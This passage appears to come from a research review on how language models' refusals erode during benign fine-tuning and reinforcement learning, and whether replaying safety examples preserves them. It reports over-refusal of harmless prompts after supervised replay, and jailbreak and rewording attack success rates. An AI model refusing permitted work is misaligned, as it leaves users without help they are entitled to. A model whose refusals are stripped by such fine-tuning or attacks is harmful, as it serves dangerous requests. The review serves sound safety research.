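The gains are modest for tests this small, since 4.2 points on AIME is little more than one problem. They may also have come from the penalty steadying the whole run, because the DAPO model's answers became increasingly random during training, while those of the model trained with both changes did not. Qin and colleagues, who developed a rival method that retests mastered prompts, found a smaller benefit when they trained a vision-language model with MCPO. The model averaged 61.3 on eight tests, against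 60.3 with plain GRPO and 61.0 with DAPO. None of these experiments measured safety behaviour.

### Slips too large to be luck

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence for drift in *ReSI-Math*. They trained models on one mathematics problem at a time, using GRPO without a KL penalty. They moved on to a second problem after up to 700 updates, then to a third, and kept testing all three. The later training left out the mastered problems, much as a permanent filter would.

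The 8-billion-parameter model solved its first problem in 16 of 16 attempts. After 50 updates on the second problem, it solved the first in only 10 of 16. Its success rate on the first problem averaged 63% over the 14 checks made while it trained on the second. If that rate had been 63% all along, the model would have had less than a one in a thousand chance of succeeding in all 16 original attempts, so selection is not a plausible explanation for the drop.

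A later test produced an even larger drop. Cui and colleagues started with a model that solved four related problems in all 64 attempts and trained it on the first problem again. After 25 updates, the model solved the four problems in only 22 of 64 attempts and had not yet improved on the retrained problem, which it solved in 10 of 16 attempts. Performance on the four problems still hadn't recovered after 200 updates.

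But the models did not always forget. The 2-billion-parameter model kept a perfect score on its first problem at every later check. The larger model kept a perfect score on its second problem throughout 700 updates on the third, a variant of the second. The drift formula would predict this if the gradients for the two problems pointed in similar directions. By analogy, training on difficult jailbreaks could preserve the refusal of blunt requests if the model processes the two kinds of request similarly enough.

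GRPO also gets no training signal when every answer in a group is wrong, because the advantages are again all zero. This happened in the same experiment when the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate on its second problem fell from 10 of 16 to zero while it was training on that problem. If a refusal slipped that far, putting the prompt back into training might not restore it without a safe answer for the model to imitate.

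Hundreds of updates on a single problem are an extreme test. These results show that performance on mastered prompts can slip, but they are poor evidence of how fast this happens in an ordinary run, where each batch contains many problems whose effects partly cancel.

### Are mastered prompts the ones most at risk?

Nguyen and colleagues measured interference in more ordinary GRPO training on about 40,000 mathematics problems. They collected correct solutions from the starting model and tracked their probability during training. Updates increasingly made these solutions less likely, even as average accuracy on four tests rose. GRPO normally uses clipping to limit how far an update can change the probability of the rollouts in a batch. Clipping had little effect outside the batch, where changes in probability exceeded the limit more and more often.

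A model may become less likely to produce a solution because it has switched to another method that works, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean it has lost a skill. The Qwen models in this study, for example, moved from writing code to reasoning in words. More importantly, accuracy fell mostly on problems where the starting model had assigned correct solutions a low probability, and it tended to rise on problems the model already solved easily. This counts against the idea that mastered examples are especially fragile, at least while training still includes them.

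The remedy Nguyen and colleagues propose filters out easy problems. It trains only on problems where the model's most likely answer is wrong, and penalises the model for forgetting the starting model's responses. Compared with GRPO, accuracy on a 500-problem test fell by half a point to two points across three models, but the chance of finding a correct answer in about 250 attempts rose on all three. Dropping easy problems therefore did little harm when combined with the penalty, but the experiment doesn't show how the filter would have done alone.

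### The Stanford arithmetic project

*Curriculum Learning for Countdown Reasoning in RL Fine-Tuning*, Li's project for a Stanford reinforcement learning class, seems to show directly that models need practice on easy examples. Li trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model to combine three or four numbers to reach a target. The training method, like GRPO, gives no signal when all the rollouts for a prompt earn the same reward.

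One version of the training sampled prompts evenly. An adaptive version favoured prompts with a success rate near 50% and gave solved prompts about a sixth of the weight of those at 50%. Accuracy on the easier, three-number problems was 0.742 with even sampling and 0.549 with adaptive sampling. A third version, which started with easy problems and later mixed in harder ones, reached 0.768. Li concludes that the adaptive model got worse at the easy problems because it stopped training on them.

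The results don't establish that the model forgot how to solve easy problems, because they compare the final models from separate runs. The adaptive model may never have reached 0.742 on those problems. Its overall accuracy was 0.393, above the 0.306 of the supervised model at the start of the pipeline, which looks more like slow learning than forgetting. Its accuracy on the harder problems was also lower than the other run's, at 0.248 compared with 0.334. Accuracy was 26% lower on both kinds of problem, whereas a lack of easy practice should have hurt the easy ones more.

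It is also unclear how much the adaptive sampling affected training. It gave unseen prompts at least thirteen times the weight of any prompt the model had seen, and Li acknowledges that early training was therefore close to uniform. The project used one random seed and 50 test problems, only 24 of them easy. It is a reason to run a better experiment, but it is weak evidence about how a difficulty filter affects a large model's arithmetic, and even weaker evidence about how it affects refusals.

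### Does gradient conflict explain lost refusals?

Research on safety fine-tuning often treats conflicting gradients as the main problem. *NeuronGuard* (2026) found that the dot product of the task and safety gradients was negative in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps. Two unrelated gradients would also have a negative dot product about half the time by chance, so the size of the conflict matters more than its sign. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) proposes removing the part of the task gradient that opposes the safety gradient. This requires safety examples to calculate the safety gradient, so a pipeline that has dropped them all can't use the method.

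In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues tested whether avoiding conflict with safety is enough to protect refusals. They fine-tuned three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmless instruction-following examples. Two versions had already received extra refusal training, one on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000, and both started with an attack success rate of zero. The original model started at 6.2%. The researchers chose the 100 examples either at random or by one of two methods for selecting those that conflict least with safety. The table gives the attack success rate after fine-tuning, in percent.

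| Starting model | Random examples | Least conflict, method 1 | Least conflict, method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2 | 52.7 | 66.7 |
| 256 extra refusals | 83.0 | 54.2 | 61.8 |
| About 10,000 extra refusals | 63.4 | 54.6 | 70.6 |

Low-conflict examples did less damage in five of six comparisons, but the models still fulfilled more than half of the harmful requests every time. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict affects how badly safety fails but isn't necessary for it to fail.

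The drift formula describes a single small step, so this doesn't contradict it. Method 1 ranks examples by how closely their gradients resemble those of harmful training data, not by how much they conflict with refusals. The ranking can also go out of date as the gradients change over the run's 25 updates. That would fit Springer and colleagues' argument that a path can start in a harmless direction and then bend.

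The training was also harsh. In a similar run on 100 harmless examples, the original model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.6 to 55.0. The learning rate was fifty times the rate Liao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning, so refusals would probably drift much more slowly under GRPO.

Even after this damage, the fine-tuned model kept some trace of the refusal. When Guo and colleagues converted its internal state at each layer into word scores, the scores for refusal words still rose towards the final layers, but those for compliant words rose earlier and higher. Copying the final layer's state from the model before fine-tuning into the damaged one restored 97% of the original preference for refusing, but this was almost bound to work because very little computation comes after the final layer.

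Their repair experiments are more convincing. Starting the answer with "I'm sorry" cut the attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model with the most refusal training, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the one with 256 extra refusals. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on 10 safety examples brought the attack success rate back to zero, and 50 safety examples were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless ones. Scores on general-knowledge tests mostly held steady after the repair, but these tests don't measure whether the model had begun to refuse harmless requests.

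## Does safety erode without safety examples, and does replay stop it?

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo became more harmful after training on ordinary instruction data such as the Alpaca dataset, though less so than after training on harmful data. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) mixed safety examples into 20,000 general instructions. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples made models much less harmful, but a model trained with 2,000 was overcautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts like "how can I kill weeds?"

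Bianchi and colleagues started from models with no safety training, so their safety examples taught refusal rather than preserving it. The experiments below started from models that had already learned to refuse at least some harmful requests. These experiments concern safety behaviour itself, but the training that eroded it was supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning.

### Three harmless tasks in six orders

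Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks in turn (code, German summaries and science questions), going through each task's 5,000 examples three times. They used LoRA, which saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones, and merged the added weights into the model after each task.

They ran all six orders on both models. Without replay, the attack success rate ended higher than it started in every run. Mistral's average rose from 52.1% to 68.7%, and Llama's from 5.8% to 33.5%. The table groups the final attack success rates, in percent, by the last task. Each cell covers two orders.

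| Last task | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 76.2 and 74.6 | 43.3 and 52.1 |
| German summaries | 73.8 and 62.5 | 33.8 and 27.9 |
| Code | 57.9 and 67.1 | 19.6 and 24.6 |

Models trained on science questions last were the least safe. Training on code first raised Llama's attack success rate from 5.8% to 30.4%, but training on it last lowered the rate in all four runs, by as much as 15 points on Mistral. The lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that refusals came back, because a useless answer to a harmful request also counts as safe.

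Science questions raised Llama's rate of harmful answers by 4.6 percentage points when they were the first task, but by 12.9 and 21.7 points when they were the last. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado conclude that a task's effect depends on the training before it. Much of this difference disappears when the effect is measured in odds. Science questions multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by 1.9 as the first task, by 1.2 and 1.6 as the second, and by 1.7 and 2.5 as the last. A similar increase in odds therefore adds more percentage points once earlier tasks have raised the rate. A developer who tested Llama after the science questions alone would have seen a rate of 10.4% and might have judged that dataset fairly safe.

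Safety can erode even when a model trains on only one task. When the researchers split 5,000 code examples into three parts and trained on them in sequence, the attack success rate rose by 17.5 points on Mistral and 22.9 on Llama. It rose less on a third model, Gemma-2-9B, from 2.1% to an average of 8.5% across the six possible orders of the parts.

### Two ways to replay the same examples

In the replay runs, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added the same 500 examples to every task: 350 harmful prompts with refusals and 150 harmless prompts with helpful answers. The model trained on three tasks with three passes each, so it saw each of these examples nine times.

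The loss has three terms:

- loss = task loss + β × replay loss + α × distillation loss

The task loss and the replay loss are both cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives a high probability to each next word of the target answer. The distillation loss is the average squared difference between the current model's logits and the starting model's, taken at each position in a stored answer. Logits are the scores a model gives every word in its vocabulary before converting them into probabilities.

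Setting α and β to 0 or 1 gives four kinds of training:

- **Tasks only** (α = 0, β = 0): the buffer has no effect.
- **Supervised replay** (α = 0, β = 1): the model learns to imitate the stored answers.
- **Logit distillation** (α = 1, β = 0): the model learns to match its earlier self on the stored answers. Continual learning researchers call this dark experience replay.
- **Both** (α = 1, β = 1).

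Suppose a stored refusal begins with "I", and the starting model gave that word a probability of 0.7. Supervised replay pushes the probability towards 1, while distillation moves it back towards 0.7 if later training has raised or lowered it. Supervised replay can therefore make the model more cautious than it was at the start, whereas distillation is meant to keep it the same.

The results match this description. The table shows percentages averaged over three of the task orders. XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, is easier than OR-Bench-Hard.

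| Training | Mistral: ASR | Mistral: over-refusal, OR-Bench-Hard | Mistral: over-refusal, XSTest | Llama: ASR | Llama: over-refusal, OR-Bench-Hard | Llama: over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 52.1 | 13.0 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 72.4 | 4.8 |
| Tasks only | 69.6 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 38.3 | 11.1 | 3.5 |
| Supervised replay | 1.0 | 66.4 | 28.0 | 1.2 | 77.2 | 24.9 |
| Logit distillation | 46.7 | 18.1 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 74.9 | 4.5 |
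| Both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 17.3 | 1.4 | 72.3 | 10.5 |

Distillation kept both models' behaviour close to the original, including its faults. Mistral still answered nearly half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused three quarters of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard. Supervised replay almost eliminated harmful answers on both models, but over-refusal on XSTest rose about fivefold or more. Combining the two methods reduced over-refusal compared with replay alone, but Mistral lost some of the safety gain.

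Neither kind of replay had much effect on how well the models learned the tasks. Mistral's final code score, for example, stayed between 53.2 and 54.1 in all four settings. A developer who checked only the task scores would miss both the lost refusals in one run and the excessive refusals in another.

The replay runs used different batching and about 10% more updates per task than the original task-only runs. To check whether this mattered, the researchers ran a control that loaded the replay buffer but ignored it in the loss. This changed the averages by at most 3.3 points, far too little to explain the main results. The pattern also held across three random seeds for one task order, and on Gemma, which was tested with a single order. Gemma's attack success rate was 15.4% after training on the tasks alone, 1.2% with supervised replay and 2.1% with distillation.

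### Did replay maintain refusals or teach them?

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado filled the replay buffer only with prompts that the starting model already handled, which are the prompts a difficulty filter removes.

Distillation on this buffer is the purer test of maintenance because it trains the model to match its own earlier behaviour. On Llama, the attack success rate started at 5.8%. After three tasks, it was 4.9% with distillation and 38.3% without replay. Examples that a filter would probably drop were therefore enough to maintain refusals through 15,000 examples of other training.

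The match with a real filter isn't exact. The researchers seem to have judged each prompt by a single response, so some may have been included by chance. This matters more for Mistral, which initially answered half of the HarmBench requests, than for Llama, which answered about one in seventeen.

Supervised replay improved safety as well as preserving it. Mistral's attack success rate fell from 52.1% to 1.0%, so the model learned to refuse many requests it had previously answered. The stored refusals came from WildJailbreak, a public safety dataset, rather than from Mistral. A prompt could pass the filter because Mistral already refused it in its own way, and Mistral could still learn a different, more reliable refusal from the stored response. This is a second reason not to assume, at least in supervised training, that a model has nothing left to learn from an example with a perfect pass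 rate.

Measurements inside the models also suggest that supervised replay taught a new way to refuse. For each checkpoint, the researchers took the average internal state on harmful prompts and subtracted the average on harmless ones. The result is called the refusal direction, and removing it from a model's internal states often stops refusals. Removing it eliminated 69% of refusals in the original Llama and 71% after distillation, which suggests that the model still refused in much the same way. After supervised replay, removing it eliminated only 6%. The new refusals may depend on a different direction or layer. The test covered only one layer and used 60 prompts.

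On Mistral, supervised replay turned the refusal direction much further from its original position than distillation did, but led to far fewer harmful answers. A developer therefore can't judge safety by checking whether this direction has changed.

The buffer's harmless examples mattered too. In two task orders on Mistral, the researchers used both replay losses and cut the buffer's share of harmful prompts from 70% to 50%. Over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard fell by 11 and 15 points, while the attack success rate rose by 5.5 and 1.2 points. If a filter drops mastered examples of both harmful and harmless prompts, the developer may need to restore both.

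Keeping these prompts in a GRPO pool would not reproduce the result, because a group in which every response is safe gives no training signal. To get the same benefit, a developer would have to add a supervised or distillation loss on the stored examples alongside the reinforcement learning.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the easy examples were necessary, because Ruellan and Benavides-Prado never replaced them with 500 harder ones, which might have protected the easy refusals equally well. They kept the buffer at 500 examples throughout, so their results don't show how few would have been enough.

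### Six continual learning methods compared

Alssum and colleagues tested how well replaying a small buffer of safety examples prevents forgetting, and compared replay with other methods. They first trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful prompts with refusals and half harmless prompts with answers. They then fine-tuned it on mathematics, film-review sentiment or code, as a company might do with a customer's data. The buffer was usually 5% of the size of the fine-tuning data, or 250 examples for mathematics and sentiment and 500 for code.

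The stored examples came from the dataset the model had just been trained on, so it had probably mastered many of them. Unlike Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, the researchers did not select examples because the model had mastered them.

They compared six methods:

- **Dark experience replay** applies the distillation loss described above to stored safety examples.
- **Refresh learning** also replays stored examples, but precedes each training step with a small step of deliberate unlearning.
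- **A-GEM** compares the task gradient with the gradient for the stored safety examples. If the two conflict, it removes the conflicting part of the task gradient.
- **Elastic weight consolidation (EWC)** penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for the safety task.
- **Learning without forgetting (LwF)** stores no safety examples. It penalises changes in the model's last internal state on the customer's own data.
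- **MagMax** merges the changes from safety training and task training after both have finished, keeping the larger change for each parameter.

The table shows the results for harmless customer data, in percent. The attack success rates are averages over three sets of harmful requests.

| Method | Mathematics: ASR | Mathematics: task score | Sentiment: ASR | Sentiment: task score | Code: ASR | Code: task score |
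|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 24.8 | 6.2 | 95.4 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.7 | 94.4 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
| Refresh learning | 0.2 | 22.0 | 0.2 | 87.3 | 0.0 | 20.1 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 22.6 | 1.6 | 95.4 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 23.8 | 1.6 | 92.2 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| LwF | 2.7 | 20.4 | 2.1 | 94.5 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
| MagMax | 16.0 | 22.8 | 2.2 | 90.4 | 9.3 | 14.6 |

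All three methods that stored safety examples kept the attack success rate below 2%. Alssum and colleagues favour dark experience replay overall, but it wasn't clearly the best on harmless data. Refresh learning had a lower attack success rate on every task, although it lost eight points of accuracy on sentiment. A-GEM was nearly as safe, and its task scores were at least as good as dark experience replay's on all three tasks.

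A-GEM's result supports the explanation that drift comes from conflicting gradients, because the method uses the stored refusals only to block the part of each update that would make them less likely, without training on them. Guo, Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that choosing low-conflict training data in advance still left their models answering more than half of the harmful requests. A-GEM may have worked better because it checks for conflict throughout training, as the gradients change.

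LwF is also evidence against the claim that only maintenance examples hold a dropped behaviour in place. It kept the attack success rate at 2.7% after mathematics training without any stored safety examples, against 66.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. A strong enough penalty on drift can therefore substitute for maintenance examples, though with some loss of mathematics accuracy. LwF's three attack success rates are identical for harmless data and for data with harmful examples mixed in, which might be a copying error, but a separate comparison gives a similar 2.8% for the harmless mathematics data.

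Dark experience replay did better than A-GEM when some of the customer's data was harmful. With 10% harmful examples, its attack success rate averaged 3.3% over the three tasks, against 12.8% for A-GEM. LwF averaged 3.0%, and Lisa, a method that alternates between safety training and task training, averaged 3.2%. Dark experience replay, LwF and Lisa are too close to rank at that level, but they differed more when a larger share of the data was harmful. When 30% of the mathematics data was harmful, 4.8% of attacks succeeded with dark experience replay, 7.1% with Lisa and 59.9% with LwF.

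On the mathematics data with 10% harmful examples, cutting the number of stored safety examples from 250 to 50 raised the attack success rate from 2.3% to only 3.5%, compared with 76.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. Fifty examples is equal to 1% of the customer's data. Maintaining safety may therefore require few stored examples, though this result comes from supervised training with direct access to the model's earlier logits.

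In the same setting, models trained with dark experience replay refused between 9% and 16% of harmless prompts, depending on the task. Models trained with ordinary fine-tuning refused about 1%, but they also answered most harmful requests. The comparison doesn't include the over-refusal rate of the safety-trained model before it was trained on the customer's data, so it's unclear whether replay raised that rate or only preserved it.

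### Replay examples that the model writes itself

Developers who fine-tune someone else's model often have no access to its original safety data. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, get around this by having the model write its own replay examples:

1. They tell the model that it once refused a request on a given topic, such as theft or cybercrime, and make it begin its reply as if repeating that request. They do this 512 times for each of 38 topics.
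2. They remove requests with very high or low perplexity (a measure of how unexpected the wording is), near-duplicates and requests that stray from the topic.
3. They give the remaining requests to the model and collect its answers.
4. A judge model checks each answer. If an answer is unsafe, the researchers tell the model that the request is harmful and ask it to refuse, then store the refusal.

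The process takes about 13 minutes on one high-end graphics processor. The researchers then replaced 10% of the task data with these examples while training four models on five tasks, including mathematics and medical questions.

The share of unsafe answers, averaged over the tasks and four safety test sets, was lower with replay on every model. It fell from 6.28% to 0.58% on Llama-3-8B, from 16.41% to 10.70% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 45.54% to 13.68% on Mistral-7B. On OLMo 2, whose safety data is public, replaying generated examples gave a slightly lower share than replaying the original ones (0.50% against 0.60%).

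This full method teaches safe behaviour as well as maintaining it, because it includes corrected answers to requests that the model had answered unsafely. Fang and colleagues came closer to testing maintenance alone in one comparison, where they replayed only requests that the model already answered safely, with its own answers as targets. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers.

| Training | OLMo 2 | Llama-3-8B |
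|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.60 | 3.73 |
| Tasks only | 0.95 | 6.28 |
| Replay of safe answers only | 0.55 | 4.99 |
| Replay with corrected failures included | 0.50 | 0.58 |

On OLMo 2, replaying only easy examples undid the small amount of erosion. On Llama it undid about half, and most of that gain came from one task. After training on grade-school mathematics, 4.53% of answers were unsafe with easy replay and 9.24% without replay. Easy replay also helped on a sentence-completion task, where the figures were 5.26% and 6.86%. On the other three tasks, the difference was at most about 0.3 points in either direction, which could be chance given the variation between runs.

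This result supports maintenance examples less strongly than Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's result on the same Llama model. Differences between the tests may explain part of the gap. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured attack success with direct requests, which resemble the harmful prompts in their buffer. Fang and colleagues included jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, where Llama was least safe before fine-tuning. Training on blunt refusals may help a model keep refusing direct requests without helping much against disguised ones.

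The training signals also differed. A stored answer gives the model one correct word at each position, whereas logits give it a target score for every word in the vocabulary. Distillation therefore provides more information about the earlier model per example, so it could preserve the behaviour better with the same number of prompts.

More replay sometimes made safety worse. When Fang and colleagues raised the share of generated examples from 10% to 30%, Llama's rate of unsafe answers on WildJailbreak after training on grade-school mathematics rose from 0.86% to 8.07%. They suggest that the extra examples add noise and blur the boundary between safe and unsafe requests. Another possibility is that the method ran out of hard examples, which are corrected failures. It aims for equal numbers of easy and hard examples, but models usually fail on fewer than 10% of the generated requests, so a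 larger mixture may contain a higher proportion of easy ones.

Fang and colleagues measured unsafe answers and task accuracy but not over-refusal. Supervised replay made Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's models refuse many harmless requests, so part of the improvement Fang and colleagues found may also have come with over-refusal.

Some developers already use generated replay in practice. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes further training of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super. The developers mixed in some of the model's original post-training data and new examples written by the unmodified model. The report lists compromised safety as one effect of forgetting, but it mentions only chat, instruction following and reasoning as target skills for the generated examples.

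### When added safety data does little or makes things worse

Mixing in data labelled as safe can make models less safe. Fang and colleagues also tried replaying examples from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, after removing the answers labelled unsafe. Llama's share of unsafe answers rose to 31.60%, five times the rate with no safety data. The same dataset also made OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 much less safe. Presumably, the remaining answers were less cautious than the models' own, so training on them taught the models to answer more requests.

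That result may help explain why replay worked poorly for Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) in *SafeAnchor*. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and code in turn and measured safety with a score out of 100 that combines refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and lack of bias. Without safety data, the score fell from 91.4 to 43.6. Mixing 10% of BeaverTails examples into each task raised the final score to only 64.8, which recovers 44% of the loss. The same mixture recovered 44% on Mistral-7B.

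Their own method reached 85.2 on Llama. It steers updates away from the parameter directions that matter most for safety, retrains on safety data if refusals fall below a threshold, and penalises the model for changing its output probabilities on 500 stored safety examples. Those examples also came from BeaverTails, but the penalty compares the model with an earlier version of itself, so it doesn't depend only on the quality of the stored answers. Because the method has several parts, the score can't be attributed to the penalty alone.

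The wording of refusals could also affect how long they last. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give the same refusal to every harmful prompt. It learned the wording almost perfectly within about 100 steps, roughly as fast as it learned to answer with an arbitrary unrelated sentence. A difficulty filter would soon drop these examples as too easy. The researchers argue that fixed refusals are easy to overwrite because they have little to do with what the request means, and that refusals written for each request should last longer.

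Their evidence for the second claim is mixed. They trained three models on different safety datasets, then fine-tuned them on benign data. Models trained with request-specific refusals always ended up safer than those trained with fixed refusals, but they had also started safer. On Mistral-7B, harmful answers rose from 10.5% to 70.1% with specific refusals and from 23.9% to 86.5% with fixed ones, an increase of about 60 points either way. On Qwen2.5-7B, the increase was slightly larger with specific refusals. It was clearly smaller only in the third comparison, at 25.5 points against 38.0. Harmful answers rose in all three comparisons even with specific refusals, so better-written refusals did not remove the need for maintenance.

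### Why the size of the erosion varies so much

Task-only training raised Llama-3-8B's rate of harmful answers by about 28 points in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments and by less than three points in Fang and colleagues' experiments. The two groups used different tasks and safety tests, so the figures aren't directly comparable. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) warns that this problem is common. Researchers usually run each experiment once with fixed settings, and different judge models can label the same answer differently. Studies disagree about whether more passes through the data make a model more or less harmful.

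The learning rate is probably one cause of the difference. *Benign Samples Matter!* (2025) reports that harmfulness after benign fine-tuning rose to a plateau at learning rates above 0.00005. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used a peak rate of 0.0002, while Fang and colleagues used 0.000002, a hundred times lower. Part of that gap is normal, because LoRA usually needs a higher rate than training all the weights. Reinforcement learning also tends to use very low rates, so the large losses of refusals in LoRA experiments may overstate the loss from a reasoning run of similar length. But reasoning runs can last much longer, and small losses can add up.

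## Do reasoning-tuned models become less safe because safety examples are missing?

A reasoning model writes out its working, called a trace, before it answers. Developers build one by training a model on long problems in mathematics and code, using imitation, RLVR or both. Safety examples usually make up a small share of this training, and some stages have none, so reasoning models can help show whether missing examples make a model less safe. These models often answer a larger share of harmful requests than similar models that reply directly. But reasoning training changes much more than the share of safety data, and some of the other changes may explain the difference better.

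### Where the gap opens in Olmo 3

Latif and colleagues compared the two main 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, Instruct and Think. Both start from the same base model and go through SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning, but only Think learns to write long reasoning traces. Each checkpoint gave one answer to each of 436 requests from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate. The table shows the percentage of answers that a judge model labelled unsafe.

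| Checkpoint | Instruct, SORRY-Bench | Think, SORRY-Bench | Instruct, AILuminate | Think, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0 | 39.0 | 35.4 | 35.4 |
| After SFT | 3.0 | 8.9 | 4.8 | 13.8 |
| After preference training | 5.3 | 12.2 | 8.9 | 18.2 |
| After reinforcement learning | 3.9 | 7.6 | 9.8 | 15.3 |

On SORRY-Bench, the finished Think model gave 33 unsafe answers and the finished Instruct model gave 17. When the two models are compared request by request, the gap is 3.7 percentage points on SORRY-Bench (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 6.2) and 5.6 points on AILuminate (3.7 to 7.5). These gaps are unlikely to be due to chance.

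The gap between Think and Instruct already existed after SFT and was wider then, at 5.9 points on SORRY-Bench and 9.0 on AILuminate. Think's reinforcement learning had no safety category, yet the model's unsafe rate fell on both tests during that stage. If the lack of safety data in that stage had made Think less safe than Instruct, the gap should have first appeared then.

The SFT stage, where the gap opened, included safety data for both models. It made up about 4% of Think's prompts. Instruct's SFT data contains examples from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, which *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) removed before adding its own safety data. A difficulty filter is not a likely cause either. According to *Olmo 3*, the filters for the SFT data check licences, formatting and accuracy, and each phase removes at most about 1% of the examples. The two models' safety data may still differ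 in amount or quality.

Preference training made both models less safe. On AILuminate, it added about 50 unsafe answers for each model, too many to be chance. The increases on SORRY-Bench are less certain, at 10 answers for Instruct and 14 for Think. Long reasoning traces can't be the only cause, since Instruct's unsafe answers increased too.

### The same weights with thinking on and off

Comparing Instruct with Think can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two models had different training data and objectives. Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, allows a cleaner test because users can switch its thinking on or off. Latif and colleagues ran the same requests from two test sets, AILuminate and SORRY-Bench, through four sizes of Qwen3 in both modes. The table gives the percentage of answers that each of three judges rated harmful. The main judge rated answers from both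 test sets, Llama Guard rated only those from AILuminate, and SORRY-Bench's own judge rated only those from SORRY-Bench.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Main judge, off | Main judge, on | Llama Guard, off | Llama Guard, on | SORRY-Bench judge, off | SORRY-Bench judge, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 47.1 | 52.8 | 20.1 | 33.3 | 68.8 | 82.8 |
| 1.7 | 31.7 | 40.8 | 9.3 | 21.8 | 50.6 | 72.8 |
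| 4 | 16.4 | 18.9 | 4.3 | 10.1 | 31.3 | 53.2 |
| 8 | 18.3 | 20.0 | 3.6 | 9.1 | 37.1 | 58.6 |

Every judge found more harmful answers with thinking on, at every model size. Both modes use the same weights, so they share the same training data, and the model can't have forgotten anything between tests. According to the main judge, the increase is about as large as the gap between Olmo's Instruct and Think models. Thinking before answering could therefore produce a gap like Olmo's without any loss of safety training.

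The size of the effect is uncertain. For the largest model, the increase is 1.7 points by the main judge's scores, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.0535), but 21.5 points by the SORRY-Bench judge's. For some of the reworded requests in a related test, the SORRY-Bench judge read the raw response, which may have included the trace. If it also read the trace here, harmful material in the trace would account for part of the larger increase. The main judge found such material in 15.5% of the largest model's traces.

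The comparison also doesn't rule out a different kind of data shortage. The two modes share weights, but they may not have learned from equal numbers of safety examples. If Qwen's developers taught refusals mostly with thinking off, the thinking mode could be less safe because it had fewer safety examples from the start. A developer could fix that by adding safety examples with reasoning traces.

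Turning thinking off does little to stop a determined user. With the most effective of 20 ways of rewording a request, the Qwen3 models fulfilled 93% to 95% of harmful requests without thinking and 98% to 99% with it.

### Supervised training on harmless traces

In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned safety-trained models on harmless reasoning data without any safety examples. Most runs used AM-DeepSeek, a public collection of model-written reasoning traces on mathematics, code and general problems. One used MetaMathQA, a set of shorter mathematics solutions. The table gives the percentage of the 300 harmful requests in HEx-PHI that each model fulfilled.

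| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | AM-DeepSeek | 10.0 | 20.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AM-DeepSeek | 13.3 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (two runs) | AM-DeepSeek | 7.0 | 6.3 and 4.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | AM-DeepSeek | 12.7 | 5.0 |
| Ministral 3 3B | AM-DeepSeek | 34.0 | 30.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MetaMathQA | 10.0 | 12.7 |

Harmful answers roughly doubled in the two smaller Qwen models trained on traces, rose slightly with MetaMathQA and fell in the other runs. If missing safety data were enough to erode refusals, they should have become more common in every run. The falls in Gemma and Ministral are hard to interpret, because both models also became worse at competition mathematics, and a confused answer to a harmful request can count as safe. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model is a better counterexample, because its score on graduate-level science questions rose in both runs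 and it still became slightly safer.

Zhu and colleagues looked for the cause in the internal states of the two models that became less safe. They gave each model 520 harmful prompts, once with a refusal and once with a compliant answer, and took the average difference between the two states as a safety direction. They compared right and wrong solutions in a similar way to get a reasoning direction. In the middle and later layers, the two directions were slightly opposed, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.13 (−1 would be exactly opposite). Learning to reason better should therefore move the model slightly away from refusing, although most of the change has nothing to do with safety.

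The evidence that this push causes the harmful answers is weaker. The states of the 7-billion-parameter model moved away from refusal, but in the smaller model the shifts in different layers almost cancelled out. The paper reports that harm increased most on the requests where the states moved furthest from refusal, with rank correlations of 0.28 and 0.48. But it counts a move away from refusal as negative, so positive correlations would mean the opposite unless the researchers reversed one of the signs.

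Their remedy, the Safety-Direction Penalty, adds one term to the training loss:

- loss = ordinary training loss + 0.5 × average squared shift along the safety direction

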